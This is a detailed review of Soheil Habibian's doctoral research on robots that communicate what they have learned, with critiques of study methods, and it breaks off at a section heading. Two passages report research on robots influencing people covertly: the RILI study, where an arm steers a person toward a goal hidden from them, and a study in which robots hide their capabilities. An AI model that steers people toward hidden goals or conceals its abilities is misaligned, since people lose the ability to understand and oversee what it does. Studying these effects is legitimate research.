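# Soheil Habibian: doctoral research on robots that show people what they have learned

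## Education, doctorate and co-authors

Soheil Habibian is a mechanical engineer who works on robots that learn from people. He was a PhD student at Virginia Tech, in Blacksburg, Virginia, from 2020 to 2024, and then joined Apple. A person can teach a robot arm a task by demonstrating it or by answering the arm's questions, but often cannot tell what the arm has learned, and may find out only when it makes a mistake, such as dropping a plate. In his doctoral research, Habibian looked for ways to show people what the arm has learned while they are still teaching it.

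### Rescue robots and soft actuators

His oldest published work involved hardly any learning. He belonged to a team at the Advanced Mobile Robotics Lab of Qazvin Azad University in Iran that built Karo, an 85-kilogram robot on tracks for searching disaster sites. Habibian, Dadvar and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Design and implementation of a maxi-sized mobile robot (Karo) for rescue missions*. Karo has four flippers for climbing and an arm that can hold 5 kilograms at full stretch. A human operator drives it remotely, and it can partly steer itself on flat ground. Habibian and Mehdi Dadvar contributed equally to the paper, which came out after Habibian had left for the United States, though its competition scores date from 2016.

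Those scores come from the Rescue Robot League, a contest within RoboCup whose obstacle courses follow American standard tests for emergency robots. Karo beat the league average in everything except exploration, where it did not run two courses reserved for fully autonomous machines. The team then took it to a fire department's training ground, where it passed 10 of 13 tests. It stalled on stairs with heavy debris when the motor drivers reached their current limit, it could not navigate through dense smoke, and its radio link became unreliable between floors. The team concluded that standard tests are a good starting point for developers but leave out much of what makes real missions hard.

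Habibian next completed a Master of Science in mechanical engineering at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania in December 2019. Keith Buffinton supervised him, and Benjamin Wheatley sat on his thesis committee. In *Analysis and Control of Fiber-Reinforced Elastomeric Enclosures (FREEs)*, Habibian (2019) gives safety as a main reason for the research, because rigid robots can injure people nearby and soft ones are less likely to. The enclosures are latex tubes with cotton string glued around them in a helix. The string hardly stretches, so a tube twists and lengthens or shortens when air enters it.

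The angle of the string decides which. In Habibian's model, air at pressure P in a tube of radius r produces a force along the tube of

πr²P(1 − 2cot²γ)

where γ is the angle between the string and the tube's axis. The expression is negative below about 55 degrees and positive above it, so a tube with a shallow winding contracts and one with a steep winding lengthens. Computer simulations agreed: under pressure a 30-degree tube shortened, while a 60-degree tube lengthened and twisted more than twice as far.

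Habibian, Wheatley and colleagues (2021) extended the thesis work in *Evaluation of two complementary modeling approaches for fiber-reinforced soft actuators*, which was partly funded by the Toyota Research Institute. They controlled a single tube using a simple model with a few springs and dampers, which predicted the tube's rotation to within 4 percent. Because that model is hard to extend to bundles of four tubes, they modeled the bundles with finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces and computes the forces on each. In a final demonstration, one tube turned a cooktop knob while a bundle of four whisked the contents of a bowl in a figure eight. They acknowledged that such tubes are still far from a dexterous arm.

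### Collab and the problem of the opaque learner

Habibian started at Virginia Tech in 2020, the same year as his adviser, Dylan Losey. According to his Virginia Tech profile, Losey arrived that year from a postdoctoral post at Stanford, after a doctorate at Rice. He runs the Collaborative Robotics Lab (Collab), whose stated goal is robots that "understand — and are understood by — their human partners". Habibian's doctorate is mostly about making robots that people can understand.

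*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm learning to put away dishes. Its owner wants it to carry plates low over the table, so that they survive a fall, and to stack them. The sequence of positions the arm moves through is a *trajectory*. A *feature* is something the robot can measure about a trajectory, such as the height at which the plate travels or its final distance from the stack. The robot has the list of features from the start, but it must learn how much the owner cares about each one and whether the owner wants it larger or smaller.

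A *reward function* combines the two and gives every trajectory a score:

R(ξ, θ) = θ · f(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, f(ξ) is its list of features and θ is a vector of weights, one per feature, scaled to length 1. Suppose the owner's weights are −0.6 for height and −0.8 for distance from the stack. A plate that travels at a height of 0.1 metres and lands on the stack scores −0.06. One that lands there after travelling at 0.5 metres scores −0.30, so the arm should choose the first. Once the robot has a good estimate of θ, it can work out the best trajectory by itself.

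People are bad at writing down such weights, so the robot has to infer them. In *learning from preferences*, it performs two or more trajectories and asks which the person likes best. The robot assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates them after each answer. The learning is *active* when the robot chooses its questions instead of drawing them at random.

*Kinesthetic teaching* is a more direct method, in which the person guides the arm through the job by hand while the robot records where it went and how it moved. The robot can then imitate the motion or use it to infer a reward function. Guiding an arm this way comes naturally to most people, but coordinating several joints at once is awkward, and a single demonstration may leave gaps. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*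 that the teacher then needs to find out whether the arm can already do the task alone and, if it can't, which part still needs work.

Suppose the arm has learned where the plates go but not how high to carry them. The owner can't see this because the information is in the robot's table of probabilities. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) divides the ways a robot can communicate what it has learned into two kinds. *Implicit communication* relies on behaviour the robot produces anyway while learning. If both trajectories in a question end at the stack and differ only in height, an observer can guess that the robot is unsure about height. *Explicit communication* adds a separate signal, such as a highlighted region on a screen or an inflatable sleeve that swells where the robot is unsure.

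A robot can use both implicit and explicit communication, and each has drawbacks. Implicit communication needs no extra equipment, but observers can misread it. For example, a question in which one plate misses the stack suggests that the robot is uncertain about stacking even when it isn't. An explicit signal can be more exact, but someone has to build the device, and a teacher with both hands on a robot arm has little attention to spare for a monitor.

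### The dissertation

Habibian (2024), *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, arranges the doctoral work roughly along this line, from implicit to explicit. Habibian first draws on behavioural economics to study what people expect of their teammates, and builds those expectations into the way a group of robots divides a job. Habibian and Losey (2022), *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, covers this work. The dissertation then turns to teaching, first with questions that help the person and the robot learn about each other, then with a soft display around the arm that a teacher can feel during kinesthetic teaching. The last part combines touch with augmented reality, which overlays images on the teacher's view of the room, and tests the combination in a case study.

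He did not do the work in this order, since the questions paper appeared about ten months before the one on teams. The team research also fits the title least closely, because the robots' behaviour there mainly conveys the person's own role in the job, and the person is more a teammate than a teacher.

Habibian's overall conclusion is that two-way communication helps robots learn faster and adapt better, and that people find the interaction more intuitive and easier to trust. Not every part of the research shows faster learning. In the questions paper, Habibian and colleagues found that their robot learned just as quickly as the best existing methods, with the advantage that people could follow what it had learned. The case for faster learning has to rest on the work on kinesthetic teaching, where the robot's signal can change what the teacher does next.

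He described his aim more informally in a November 2023 Virginia Tech video, *Robots collaborating with humans*, saying that more intelligent robots would be able "to understand the human, and to be understood by the human". He said the research combines AI, control and robotics, and gave as example uses a factory worker teaching a robot to assemble a product and assistive robots for people with physical disabilities. Because robots are no longer confined to cages on manufacturing lines, he said, people now need to teach them at close quarters, which requires safety and communication. He added that progress in machine learning gives robots new capabilities but also creates new problems, and that this keeps him looking for the next algorithm.

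### Co-authors and their papers

Losey is a co-author of all the Collab papers listed on Habibian's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Ananth Jonnavittula, who began his doctorate in the same year as Habibian, worked with the two of them on the questions paper.

The touch display came out of a partnership with Purdue University, where Antonio Alvarez Valdivia worked with Laura Blumenschein. Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues presented the first version, without Habibian, in *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021). Habibian joined for the longer 2022 paper, which added displays with several separately controlled rings. He then led the 2023 review, with Alvarez Valdivia, Blumenschein and Losey as co-authors.

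Two other Collab students brought Habibian into their own projects, which were about making robots learn well and had little to do with showing people what the robots had learned. Sagar Parekh led the first, *RILI* ("Robustly Influencing Latent Intent"; Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022), in which a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table to a person, who stacked them into a tower. The arm earned a reward for each block in the right place in a target order that the person never saw. It used the last few rounds to predict how the person would respond to the next arrangement, and spaced the blocks so that the person's habits would produce the target order.

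Eighteen people played 35 rounds each. The arm's reward settled at a higher level with RILI than with SILI, an earlier method that assumes a partner's way of reacting stays fixed. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers told participants which stacking rule to follow, such as top down or from the middle out, and had trained the arm beforehand on simulated partners with similar rules. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail with someone whose habits differ enough from those in training. The study is also unusual among Habibian's work, because its robot steers people towards a goal hidden from them.

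Shaunak Mehta led the second project, *Waypoint-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks* (Mehta, Habibian and Losey, 2024). In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error against a reward function that it already has. The usual methods learn hundreds of tiny movements. Mehta's robot learns a handful of waypoints, such as a drawer handle and then a spot further back, and leaves the motion between them to an ordinary controller. For each waypoint, it tries positions, records the rewards, and gradually favours the positions with higher rewards, like a gambler testing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. To balance trying new positions against repeating good ones, it keeps ten separate estimates of the reward and picks among them at random. When its trials for one waypoint are over, it freezes what it has learned there and starts on the next.

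After training on a real arm, the robot lifted a block in 16 of 20 trials and opened a drawer at least partly in all 20. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, never completed either task with the same amount of training. The method also scored highest on all six simulated tasks that Mehta and colleagues tried. Some of the advantage comes from the designer, who has to decide how many waypoints the task needs and write a reward that marks each stage of it. In the real trials, the object's starting position varied only within a square 6 centimetres across. The method can't handle a task like balancing a pole, which has no natural stopping points.

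That paper appeared in March 2024, in Habibian's last year at the lab. The Collaborative Robotics Lab's *People* page lists Apple as his next employer. Parekh and Mehta went on to Fujitsu. Jonnavittula writes on his *About me* page that he now works on imitation learning for humanoid robots at a company called Foundation.

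## Questions that show what a robot has learned

A robot that learns from preferences normally picks an *informative question*, one whose answer should teach it as much as possible about what the person wants. When the dish-stacking arm is unsure only about height, it might ask its owner to choose between a motion that carries the plate low and places it on the stack and one that keeps the plate high throughout and so never reaches the stack. The answer helps the arm learn the preferred height, but the second motion misleads the owner about whether the arm has learned to stack.

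In *Here's What I've Learned*, published in final form in September 2022, Habibian and colleagues treat this misunderstanding as something a robot can predict and avoid. They propose that the robot instead ask *revealing questions*, which it chooses to show the person watching what it has and hasn't learned.

### Predicting what a person will conclude

The robot represents what it knows as probabilities over the possible weights θ in its reward function. Nobody could guess all of those probabilities from watching an arm move, so the method condenses them into a short summary, z*. In effect, the robot takes many sets of weights it considers plausible, works out the best trajectory for each, and measures the features of those trajectories. The summary lists the mean and standard deviation of each feature. The means describe what the robot would do if it started work now, and the standard deviations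 show which parts of that behaviour it is still unsure about.

The person can't see z* and has to infer it from the robot's questions. Habibian's model assumes that the person remembers only the last k questions, thinks the robot's knowledge stays fixed during those questions, and expects the robot to ask about behaviour that resembles what it has learned. The model therefore leaves out the person's own answers, because someone who thinks the robot's knowledge is fixed has no reason to think the last answer changed it.

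For a question Q, let μ_Q and σ_Q be the means and standard deviations of the features across the trajectories it contains. The model gives the probability that a robot with knowledge z would ask Q as proportional to

exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

The double bars mean the distance between two lists of numbers, so a question is more likely the closer it is to z. The person's belief in each possible z is the product of these values over the last k questions and the person's prior belief in that z.

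A constructed example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the arm's z* is a stacking error of 0 ± 0 and a height of 0.5 ± 0.3, and the arm shows two trajectories that both reach the stack, at average heights of 0.2 and 0.8. Their heights have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the question matches z* exactly and gets a weight of 1. If one plate misses the stack by 0.6 and the heights stay the same, the stacking error has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared distance from z* is then 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the weight falls to exp(−0.18), or about 0.84. Over three such questions, the combined weight falls to about 0.58.

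A rival theory, that the arm is unsure about stacking as well as height, fits the flawed question perfectly and keeps a weight of 1. If the owner starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, and the constants of proportionality are equal, one flawed question does little harm in this model, lowering the probability of the true theory to about 46 percent. Three lower it to about 37 percent, so a run of flawed questions leads the owner to the wrong conclusion.

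The formula is a guess about how people think, and it is the same for everybody. The lab has since tried to have robots learn how a person thinks instead. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* describes later methods that adapt a robot's signals to a particular person by looking for signals that make the person's actions depend more closely on what the robot has learned.

### Choosing the question

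To combine the two aims, the robot picks the question that maximizes

I(θ; q | Q) + λ · b_H(z*)

The first term is the information gain, which is how much the robot expects its uncertainty about θ to shrink once it hears the answer q. The second contains b_H(z*), which is how strongly the person would believe the true summary z* after seeing the question. The designer sets λ. When λ is zero, the robot asks purely informative questions, and when λ is very large, it asks purely revealing ones. At values in between, the arm might show one plate that stays low throughout and another that starts high and comes down at the end. Both plates land on the stack, and the owner's choice still gives evidence about height.

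The robot creates these pairs by starting with one trajectory, adding random noise to points along it, and pairing the results at random. In the studies with a real arm, this gave it between 100 and 200 questions to choose from, so its question could only be as clear as the clearest of those.

Habibian and colleagues illustrate a purely revealing question with one plate that goes low then high and another that goes high then low. They explain that the pair shows the robot's uncertainty about height, but the robot learns nothing from the answer because the average heights are equal. This doesn't quite fit their formula. If the height feature is the same for both plates, its standard deviation is 0 rather than 0.3, and in the constructed example the pair would get a weight of about 0.91, less than the pair at 0.2 and 0.8. There is probably a different reason why the robot learns little from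 purely revealing questions. A robot that is nearly certain will show two nearly identical trajectories, and a choice between those carries almost no information.

The paper also has a short proof that the combined rule drifts towards revealing questions over time. Each answer leaves less to learn, so the information gain shrinks towards zero and eventually only the second term matters. The proof assumes that the person's preferences never change and that every answer matches them. It covers only the long run, so it doesn't show how many questions the shift takes.

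Habibian and his co-authors see a safety benefit in this shift. A robot can be confident but wrong, for instance because the person answered a few questions badly. If it keeps showing what it plans to do, the person has a chance to notice. That seems right in principle, but they didn't set up an experiment to test it with a confident but mistaken robot.

### Surveys and simulations

The first test was an online survey of 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They watched videos of a robot arm learning three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. After each set of three questions, they rated how well the arm understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

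When the arm was unsure only about height, people rated height 2.71 on average, the bowl 4.15 and the ball 4.67. When it was unsure about both height and the ball, they rated height 2.22, the ball 2.17 and the bowl 3.57. People put the preferences in the right order both times, but their ratings weren't perfectly precise. The bowl's rating fell by more than half a point when the arm became unsure about the ball, even though the arm was confident about the bowl in both cases.

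This survey used only questions meant to reveal what the robot had learned. The researchers reasoned that if people couldn't interpret the clearest questions, they were unlikely to interpret less clear ones. The survey therefore supports the idea that people can interpret revealing questions, but it doesn't compare them with ordinary ones.

In a second survey, also of 50 people, it made no significant difference whether an arm that was unsure about two things showed them together or one at a time (p = .66). The researchers warn that showing everything at once may stop working when there are many more than three preferences.

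They then ran simulations with 100 artificial users in each of two settings, a robot arm and a self-driving car. Each user answered 20 questions and could reply "I don't know". The robot's *regret* is the reward lost by acting on what it has learned instead of on what the person really wants. The table below shows the results for the arm after 20 questions. Lower numbers are better in every column.

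| Type of question | Gap between what the robot knew and what the user thought it knew | Regret | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Informative only | 0.73 | below 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing only | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Combined (λ = 1) | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 33% |

The first column is weak evidence about people. The simulated users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so the robot was almost bound to do well. The regret figures are more useful, because they show that the revealing term didn't noticeably slow the robot's learning. Habibian and colleagues describe the combined questions as slightly easier to answer than the informative ones. By the end of the 20 questions there was no sign of this, and the combined questions got slightly more "I don't know" answers.

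Varying λ confirmed the trade-off. At λ = 10, the gap in understanding narrowed to 0.33, but regret rose to 0.008. At λ = 100, regret reached 0.02, no better than with random questions. Habibian and his colleagues recommend starting at λ = 1. A simulated user who remembered three questions got a better idea of what the robot knew, but one who remembered only the latest question never did.

### Tests with a real arm

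Ten people then taught a Fetch robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. They did each task twice, once with informative questions and once with combined ones, without knowing which was which. The arm asked eight questions each time. On 7-point scales, people rated the combined questions easier to answer (5.40 against 4.12), better at revealing what the arm had learned (5.22 against 3.12) and better focused on particular parts of the task (4.97 against 3.72).

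At the end, the arm performed what it had learned, and people rated how well this matched their wishes. The combined method scored 5.92 and the informative one 5.47, but the difference was not significant. This rating is the main evidence from real users that the two methods learn equally well. Because only ten people took part and the rating covered only the end result, it would not show a modest difference in how fast the methods learn.

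The follow-up study, with ten new people, is more convincing because they had to use what they had understood. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up, but it could still learn the right shelf and how far back to place the cup. After 12 informative questions, people rated its knowledge of the shelf at 4.50 out of 7 and of the distance at 4.15, although it had learned both. After 12 combined questions, the ratings were 6.05 and 6.60.

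According to the paper's text, people who saw the combined questions also recognized that the arm hadn't learned the cup, but the appendix doesn't support this. It gives the cup a rating of 6.75 with combined questions and 4.45 with informative ones, which would mean that people thought the arm understood the cup best of all. The appendix gives the same two figures for a separate question about how interpretable the robot was, so someone probably copied a row by mistake. The discrepancy matters because the cup was the only preference that tested whether people could spot a gap in the arm's knowledge.

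In the other task, stacking, people could stop teaching and put the arm to work whenever they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With combined questions, people stopped after about six. With informative questions, nobody felt confident enough to stop, and all ten answered the maximum of 12.

Halving the number of questions is the clearest practical benefit in the paper. But the informative robot was a fairly weak baseline, since it never showed people what it currently planned to do. A designer could make it perform its best trajectory every few questions, but the study didn't test this.

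The significance tests also need caution. They have 78 and 38 degrees of freedom, too many for ten people counted once each, which suggests that the analysis treated repeated ratings from one person as independent. That would make the p-values too small. The two-point difference in how much the questions revealed is large enough that it is probably real, but the smaller differences are less certain.

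Some participants also didn't know which part of a question to judge. One trajectory might stack the plate correctly but at the wrong height, while the other kept the right height but stacked the plate incorrectly. The researchers had expected people to choose based on the preference that mattered more to them. Their working hypothesis was that a question can vary several things at once if it is meant to show what the robot has learned, but should vary only one if it is meant to gather information.

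### Later work by other groups

In 2026, two other groups took up these problems, though neither of them tested Habibian's selection rule against their own methods.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, directly address the confusion about what to judge. Their robot starts from demonstrations from which it learned some feature poorly, and introduces each question with a sentence asking the person to focus on that feature. Twelve people answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. The added sentence made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and the robot learned a more accurate reward function.

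The sentence naming a feature also had drawbacks. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize that feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance the features without help. When people ranked the versions, they showed no significant preference for those with the sentence. In simulations where only one feature needed work, the sentence helped the robot at first but later hindered its learning, because answers about a single feature give no information about how to weigh it against the others. The researchers also made sure the robot in the user study always named the right feature, which a real robot might not do.

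Participants in the user study of *CRED* (2026), another method for choosing preference questions, also found its questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding, even though CRED doesn't model what the person is thinking. Ease is therefore a poor measure of whether people have understood what the robot is learning.

An earlier experiment by the MIT group tested the simple alternative of letting the robot perform what it has learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people give a real robot arm extra demonstrations. Beforehand, people either got no guidance, watched the arm perform the task as it had learned it so far, or read a sentence naming the feature it was unsure about. Watching the arm was no better than no guidance (p = .966), and in both cases the learned reward function got slightly worse on average. It got slightly better when people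 read the sentence, partly because the learning algorithm could then assume that they had paid attention to the named feature.

This is a reason for caution about any method that relies on people interpreting a robot's motion, though it doesn't directly test revealing questions. A single performance shows what the robot would do but not where it is unsure, whereas two contrasting trajectories can show both.

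In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) call Habibian's paper the closest work to their own, but question whether the robot should choose the questions. A robot that doesn't know the goal can expect to learn at most one bit from a choice between two options, equivalent to ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the goal can often pick a pair that rules out more. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, a teacher who also knew exactly what the robot had learned needed about half as many rounds as a robot asking its own questions.

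Teachers rarely know that much, especially when several people teach the same robot. So Mirenzi and Admoni have the robot begin a person's turn by showing two arrangements with the preferred one marked, to state something it has already learned. It picks the pair that should best correct what that teacher wrongly believes about the robot. Habibian's robot also models the person's beliefs, but it has to use the same question both to learn and to show what it has learned.

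Mirenzi and Admoni tested this on 101 people, who taught a simulated robot to lay a table while taking turns with an artificial co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot got closer to the true reward function when it made these targeted statements than when it made none or only summarized its beliefs. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from the participants' own turns, the targeted statements still did better than no statements but had no significant advantage over the summary. Their analysis left out two blocks in which the robot asked its own questions, so the evidence that teachers should choose the examples still comes from simulations.

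## Dividing work between robots and people

In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, Habibian and Losey ask how robots should divide a job so that someone nearby wants to help. In their example, two robot arms are clearing three tennis balls off a table while a person sits at one end. The person can see what the job is but doesn't know which ball, if any, the arms are leaving for them. In most earlier research on teams of robots and people, the person was already a member of the team.

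Behavioural economics suggests that people consider more than efficiency when choosing a team. Habibian and Losey hypothesise that people will join a team when their role is clear and the work is evenly shared. A *subtask allocation* is a list of who does what, such as ball 1 for the first arm, ball 2 for the second and ball 3 for the person. It is *legible* if someone can work it out correctly by watching the robots move. As with revealing questions, the robots communicate implicitly, choosing their behaviour by predicting what an observer will conclude from it.

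### Working out the plan from the motion

The method models the observer as someone who starts with a probability for each possible allocation a, watches the arms follow a trajectory ξ, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(a | ξ) = P(ξ | a) · P(a) / Σ P(ξ | a′) · P(a′)

The sum runs over every allocation a′, so the probabilities add up to 1. P(ξ | a) is how likely the arms would be to move this way if a were the plan. For the tennis balls, each moment of the motion contributes a factor of exp(−d), where d is how far the arms still are from the balls assigned to them under a. The observer therefore expects each arm to head roughly towards its own ball.

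Suppose balls 1, 2 and 3 lie in a row at positions 0, 2 and 4, and the person sits next to ball 3. If the two arms and the person each take one ball, there are six possible allocations, which the observer initially considers equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, let d be the sum of the two arms' distances from their assigned balls at a single moment. The first arm is at 0.5 and the second at 3.5. If the plan is ball 1 for the first arm and ball 3 for the second, d is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the plan's weight is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The weights of the other five allocations add up to about 0.29, so the observer gives this plan a probability of about 56 percent.

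### Choosing the allocation and the motion together

Earlier work on legible motion mostly dealt with a single robot whose goal was already set. The robot exaggerates its movement, for instance by swinging wide of other objects, so that an observer can tell early where it is going. Habibian and Losey's robots also choose the goals. For each allocation, they search for the trajectory that conveys it most clearly. They then pick the allocation whose best trajectory gives the highest P(a | ξ).

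The allocation matters because some plans are hard to convey no matter how the arms move. If balls 2 and 3 lie close together and one arm reaches for ball 3, the person may think it is reaching for ball 2. If the arms take both of those balls, ball 1 is obviously left over.

This rule is for a person who is only watching and might want to understand the whole plan. Someone who takes part mainly needs to know their own job, not which arm takes which of the other balls. For participants, the robots therefore maximize the total probability of all the allocations that give the person the same subtasks instead.

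The two rules can favour different motions. In the row of balls, if both arms hover at position 1, halfway between balls 1 and 2, an observer can't tell which arm will take which ball. The two most likely full allocations therefore have a probability of only about 39 percent each, but both leave ball 3 for the person, which makes that job 79 percent likely. With the arms at 0.5 and 3.5, the person's most likely job is ball 2, with a probability of 56 percent. The rule for watching selects the motion with the arms apart, while the rule for taking part selects the one with the arms together. If the arms kept hovering at position 1, the person would soon be almost certain about ball 3 but never more than 50 percent sure which arm was taking ball 1.

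### Two measures of fairness

A clear role can still be an unattractive one, so Habibian and Losey add a fairness score. They tried two versions, both of which are 0 when a team member has exactly an equal share and negative otherwise. *Equality of allocation* counts subtasks:

fairness of member i = −| (number of subtasks ÷ number of members) − subtasks given to i |

*Equality of effort* uses the distance each member has to travel:

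fairness of member i = −| (total distance ÷ number of members) − distance travelled by i |

If each member of the tennis-ball team takes one ball, but the person has to reach 0.9 metres and each arm only 0.3, everyone scores 0 on the first measure and the allocation counts as perfectly fair. An equal share of the 1.5 metres is 0.5, so the person scores −0.4 on the second measure and each arm −0.2.

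When the person is watching, the robots add up every member's fairness, which here gives −0.8 for effort, and then add the legibility term. When the person is taking part, the robots count only that person's fairness, so one arm could take two balls while the other did nothing. As long as the person had one subtask, the allocation would still count as perfectly fair by number of subtasks.

The formula has no weight to balance fairness against legibility. With three balls and three members, giving the person none or two lowers the score by a full point, while legibility can raise it by at most one. An equal split therefore always scores best, however unclear the plan is. When fairness is measured by effort, the balance depends on the units. A penalty of 0.4 in metres becomes 40 in centimetres, which would far outweigh legibility.

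### Online studies

Habibian and Losey recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them simulated teams of three in two games. In a pursuit game, coloured agents moved towards grey targets. In a cooking game based on *Overcooked*, chefs went to fetch ingredients and utensils.

The first 50 people compared legible teams with efficient ones, which aimed to finish as quickly as possible. They watched the first three, six and nine seconds of each team's motion and guessed every agent's subtask at each stage. In both games, more people got all three agents right when the team was legible. They then saw three pairs of teams per game and chose which team in each pair they would rather join. In the pursuit game, they chose the legible team 111 times and the efficient one 39 times. In the cooking game, the split was about 104 to 46, judging by the reported test statistic.

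The comparison favoured the legible teams, because Habibian and Losey deliberately picked efficient allocations that were not legible. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of legibility, but it exaggerates what a designer would gain in practice. They point out that many ways of clearing the table are equally efficient. Some of those will be easy to understand, and a robot team could choose one without losing speed.

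The other 50 people saw eight pairs of legible teams in each game, with only one fair team in each pair. In the cooking game, where fairness meant an equal number of subtasks, people chose the fair team 77 percent of the time. In the pursuit game, where it meant equal effort, they chose it 47 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split (p = .271).

Habibian and Losey suggest that the unequal distances didn't seem to matter to people who were only watching. People may also not have noticed them. An idle chef stands out in a video, but comparing the lengths of three moving paths takes some effort. Each measure was tested in only one game, so the difference in results could also come from the games.

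As in the questions paper, the significance tests treated every choice as independent. The statistics match 150 choices per game in the first study and 400 in the second, rather than 50 people. This doesn't change the conclusions here, because the significant preferences are large enough to hold up even if each person's answers counted only once. A bigger limitation of the first study is that the preference for legible teams rests on only three pairs of videos per game.

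### Working with two real arms

Eleven people from Virginia Tech then worked alongside two different robot arms, a Fetch and a Franka Emika Panda, to clear three tennis balls off a table. Nobody told them which ball was theirs, so they watched the arms start to move, pressed a button to pause the arms when they felt sure, and took a ball. The arms then cleared the remaining balls. Each person compared four pairs of efficient and legible teams, with the balls either evenly spaced or two of them close together.

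People identified their own ball correctly more often with the legible teams, but they didn't decide any faster (p = .189). Legibility apparently helped them reach the right answer without making them feel sure of it sooner. They also preferred to keep working with the legible teams, even though the legible plan often made them reach across the table. The average rating favoured the legible team in all four pairs, significantly so in three. Habibian and Losey had deliberately chosen efficient plans that were hard to read, so part of the preference may be relief at not having to guess.

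In the fairness part, each person compared two pairs of legible teams. In one pair, the unfair team left them the farthest ball and the fair team the closest. In the other, the unfair team left them two balls and the fair team one. People preferred the fair teams (p < .001), this time on both measures.

A simpler explanation is that people like doing less work. In both pairs, the fair team also gave the person less to do. To separate fairness from effort, the researchers would have needed a team that gave the person less than an equal share, such as no balls at all. By the count of subtasks, that team is as unfair as one that leaves the person two balls. If people had still preferred it, effort rather than fairness would have explained their preference.

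This also weakens the comparison between watching and taking part. Habibian and Losey suggest that fairness matters less to people watching a team than to those working in it, and *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper for this point. But the results in the two settings differed only for equality of effort, and the in-person version replaced distances on a screen with a long reach across a real table. Online viewers of the cooking game also cared a good deal about fairness.

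Chang and colleagues' experiments raise a different problem with equal shares. Six people decorated cookies in a virtual bakery while a simulated robot handed out the work. One version of the robot was designed to even out both how well the work suited each person's skills and how much they liked it. The researchers' formula predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for this version, but people gave it 3.33, not much more than the 2.67 they gave a version designed only for speed. The most capable people wanted more of the work they were best at. Six people is too few to settle the question, but Habibian and Losey's measures ignore differences in ability, counting a metre of reaching as the same effort for a person and a robot arm.

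### Would people actually join?

The paper is about encouraging people to join a team, but nobody in the studies decided whether to join one. The online participants had to choose between two teams. The people in the lab had already agreed to take part, and said which team they would rather continue with. The results therefore show what kind of team people prefer, but that is weaker evidence about whether a factory worker walking past would stop to help. A direct test would leave people free to ignore the robots and count how many joined in.

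The robots also chose one allocation, assumed that the person would follow it, and, unlike the arm in RILI, never changed it in response to what the person did. Habibian and Losey designed them this way so that they could study how people react to robots without the robots reacting in turn. In ordinary use, some people will take the wrong ball or decide not to help, and the robots would need a new plan. A robot that adapted well might also have less need to be legible, since it could wait for the person to choose a ball and take one of the others.

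The studies didn't measure whether legible teams get more done. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested this with simulated agents. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect items of food, and a follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up an item alone. On every size of grid, teams with a legible leader did at least as well as teams whose leader took the most efficient route. So a detour by one member can make up for the time it takes if it keeps the other from going to the wrong place. However, the follower was a program that inferred the leader's goal using Bayes' rule, and people may read such signals more slowly or less consistently.

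Research from Habibian's lab found cases where the detour isn't worth it. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, studied a person and a robot with a shared goal, such as building a tall tower of blocks, when the person doesn't know how capable the robot is. They showed mathematically that the team can sometimes do better if the robot hides its ability, especially when they work together only briefly or the person is slow to learn from the robot's actions. In studies with 43 people, participants earned more in short interactions with robots that hid their ability, and rated them about as highly as transparent ones.

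Clearing three balls is also a short interaction, but it hides different information from the person. Someone can add a block to a tower without knowing how far the robot can reach, but if they don't know which ball is theirs, they may reach for the same one as a robot arm. Legibility is therefore probably most useful when a wrong guess would put two team members on the same subtask.

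## Touch and visual signals of a robot's uncertainty

A robot that communicates through its motion may have to move less efficiently to make itself clear. A separate signal avoids this problem. Habibian's lab worked with Purdue to develop one, an inflatable sleeve called a *wrapped haptic display* ("haptic" means relating to touch). The sleeve swells when the robot is unsure what to do and slackens when the robot is confident, so a person guiding the arm can feel which parts of the task still need teaching.

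Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues put the display on the robot's arm because the teacher's hands are already there. Fingertips are the most sensitive place for a touch signal, but a device worn on them gets in the way of teaching. A wristband leaves the fingers free but separates the signal from the task.

The sleeve, the first perception test and the first teaching study come from the 2021 paper by Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, which Habibian did not co-author. The follow-up perception test and the work with several signals come from the longer 2023 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Haptics*, which he did co-author.

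### Turning uncertainty into pressure

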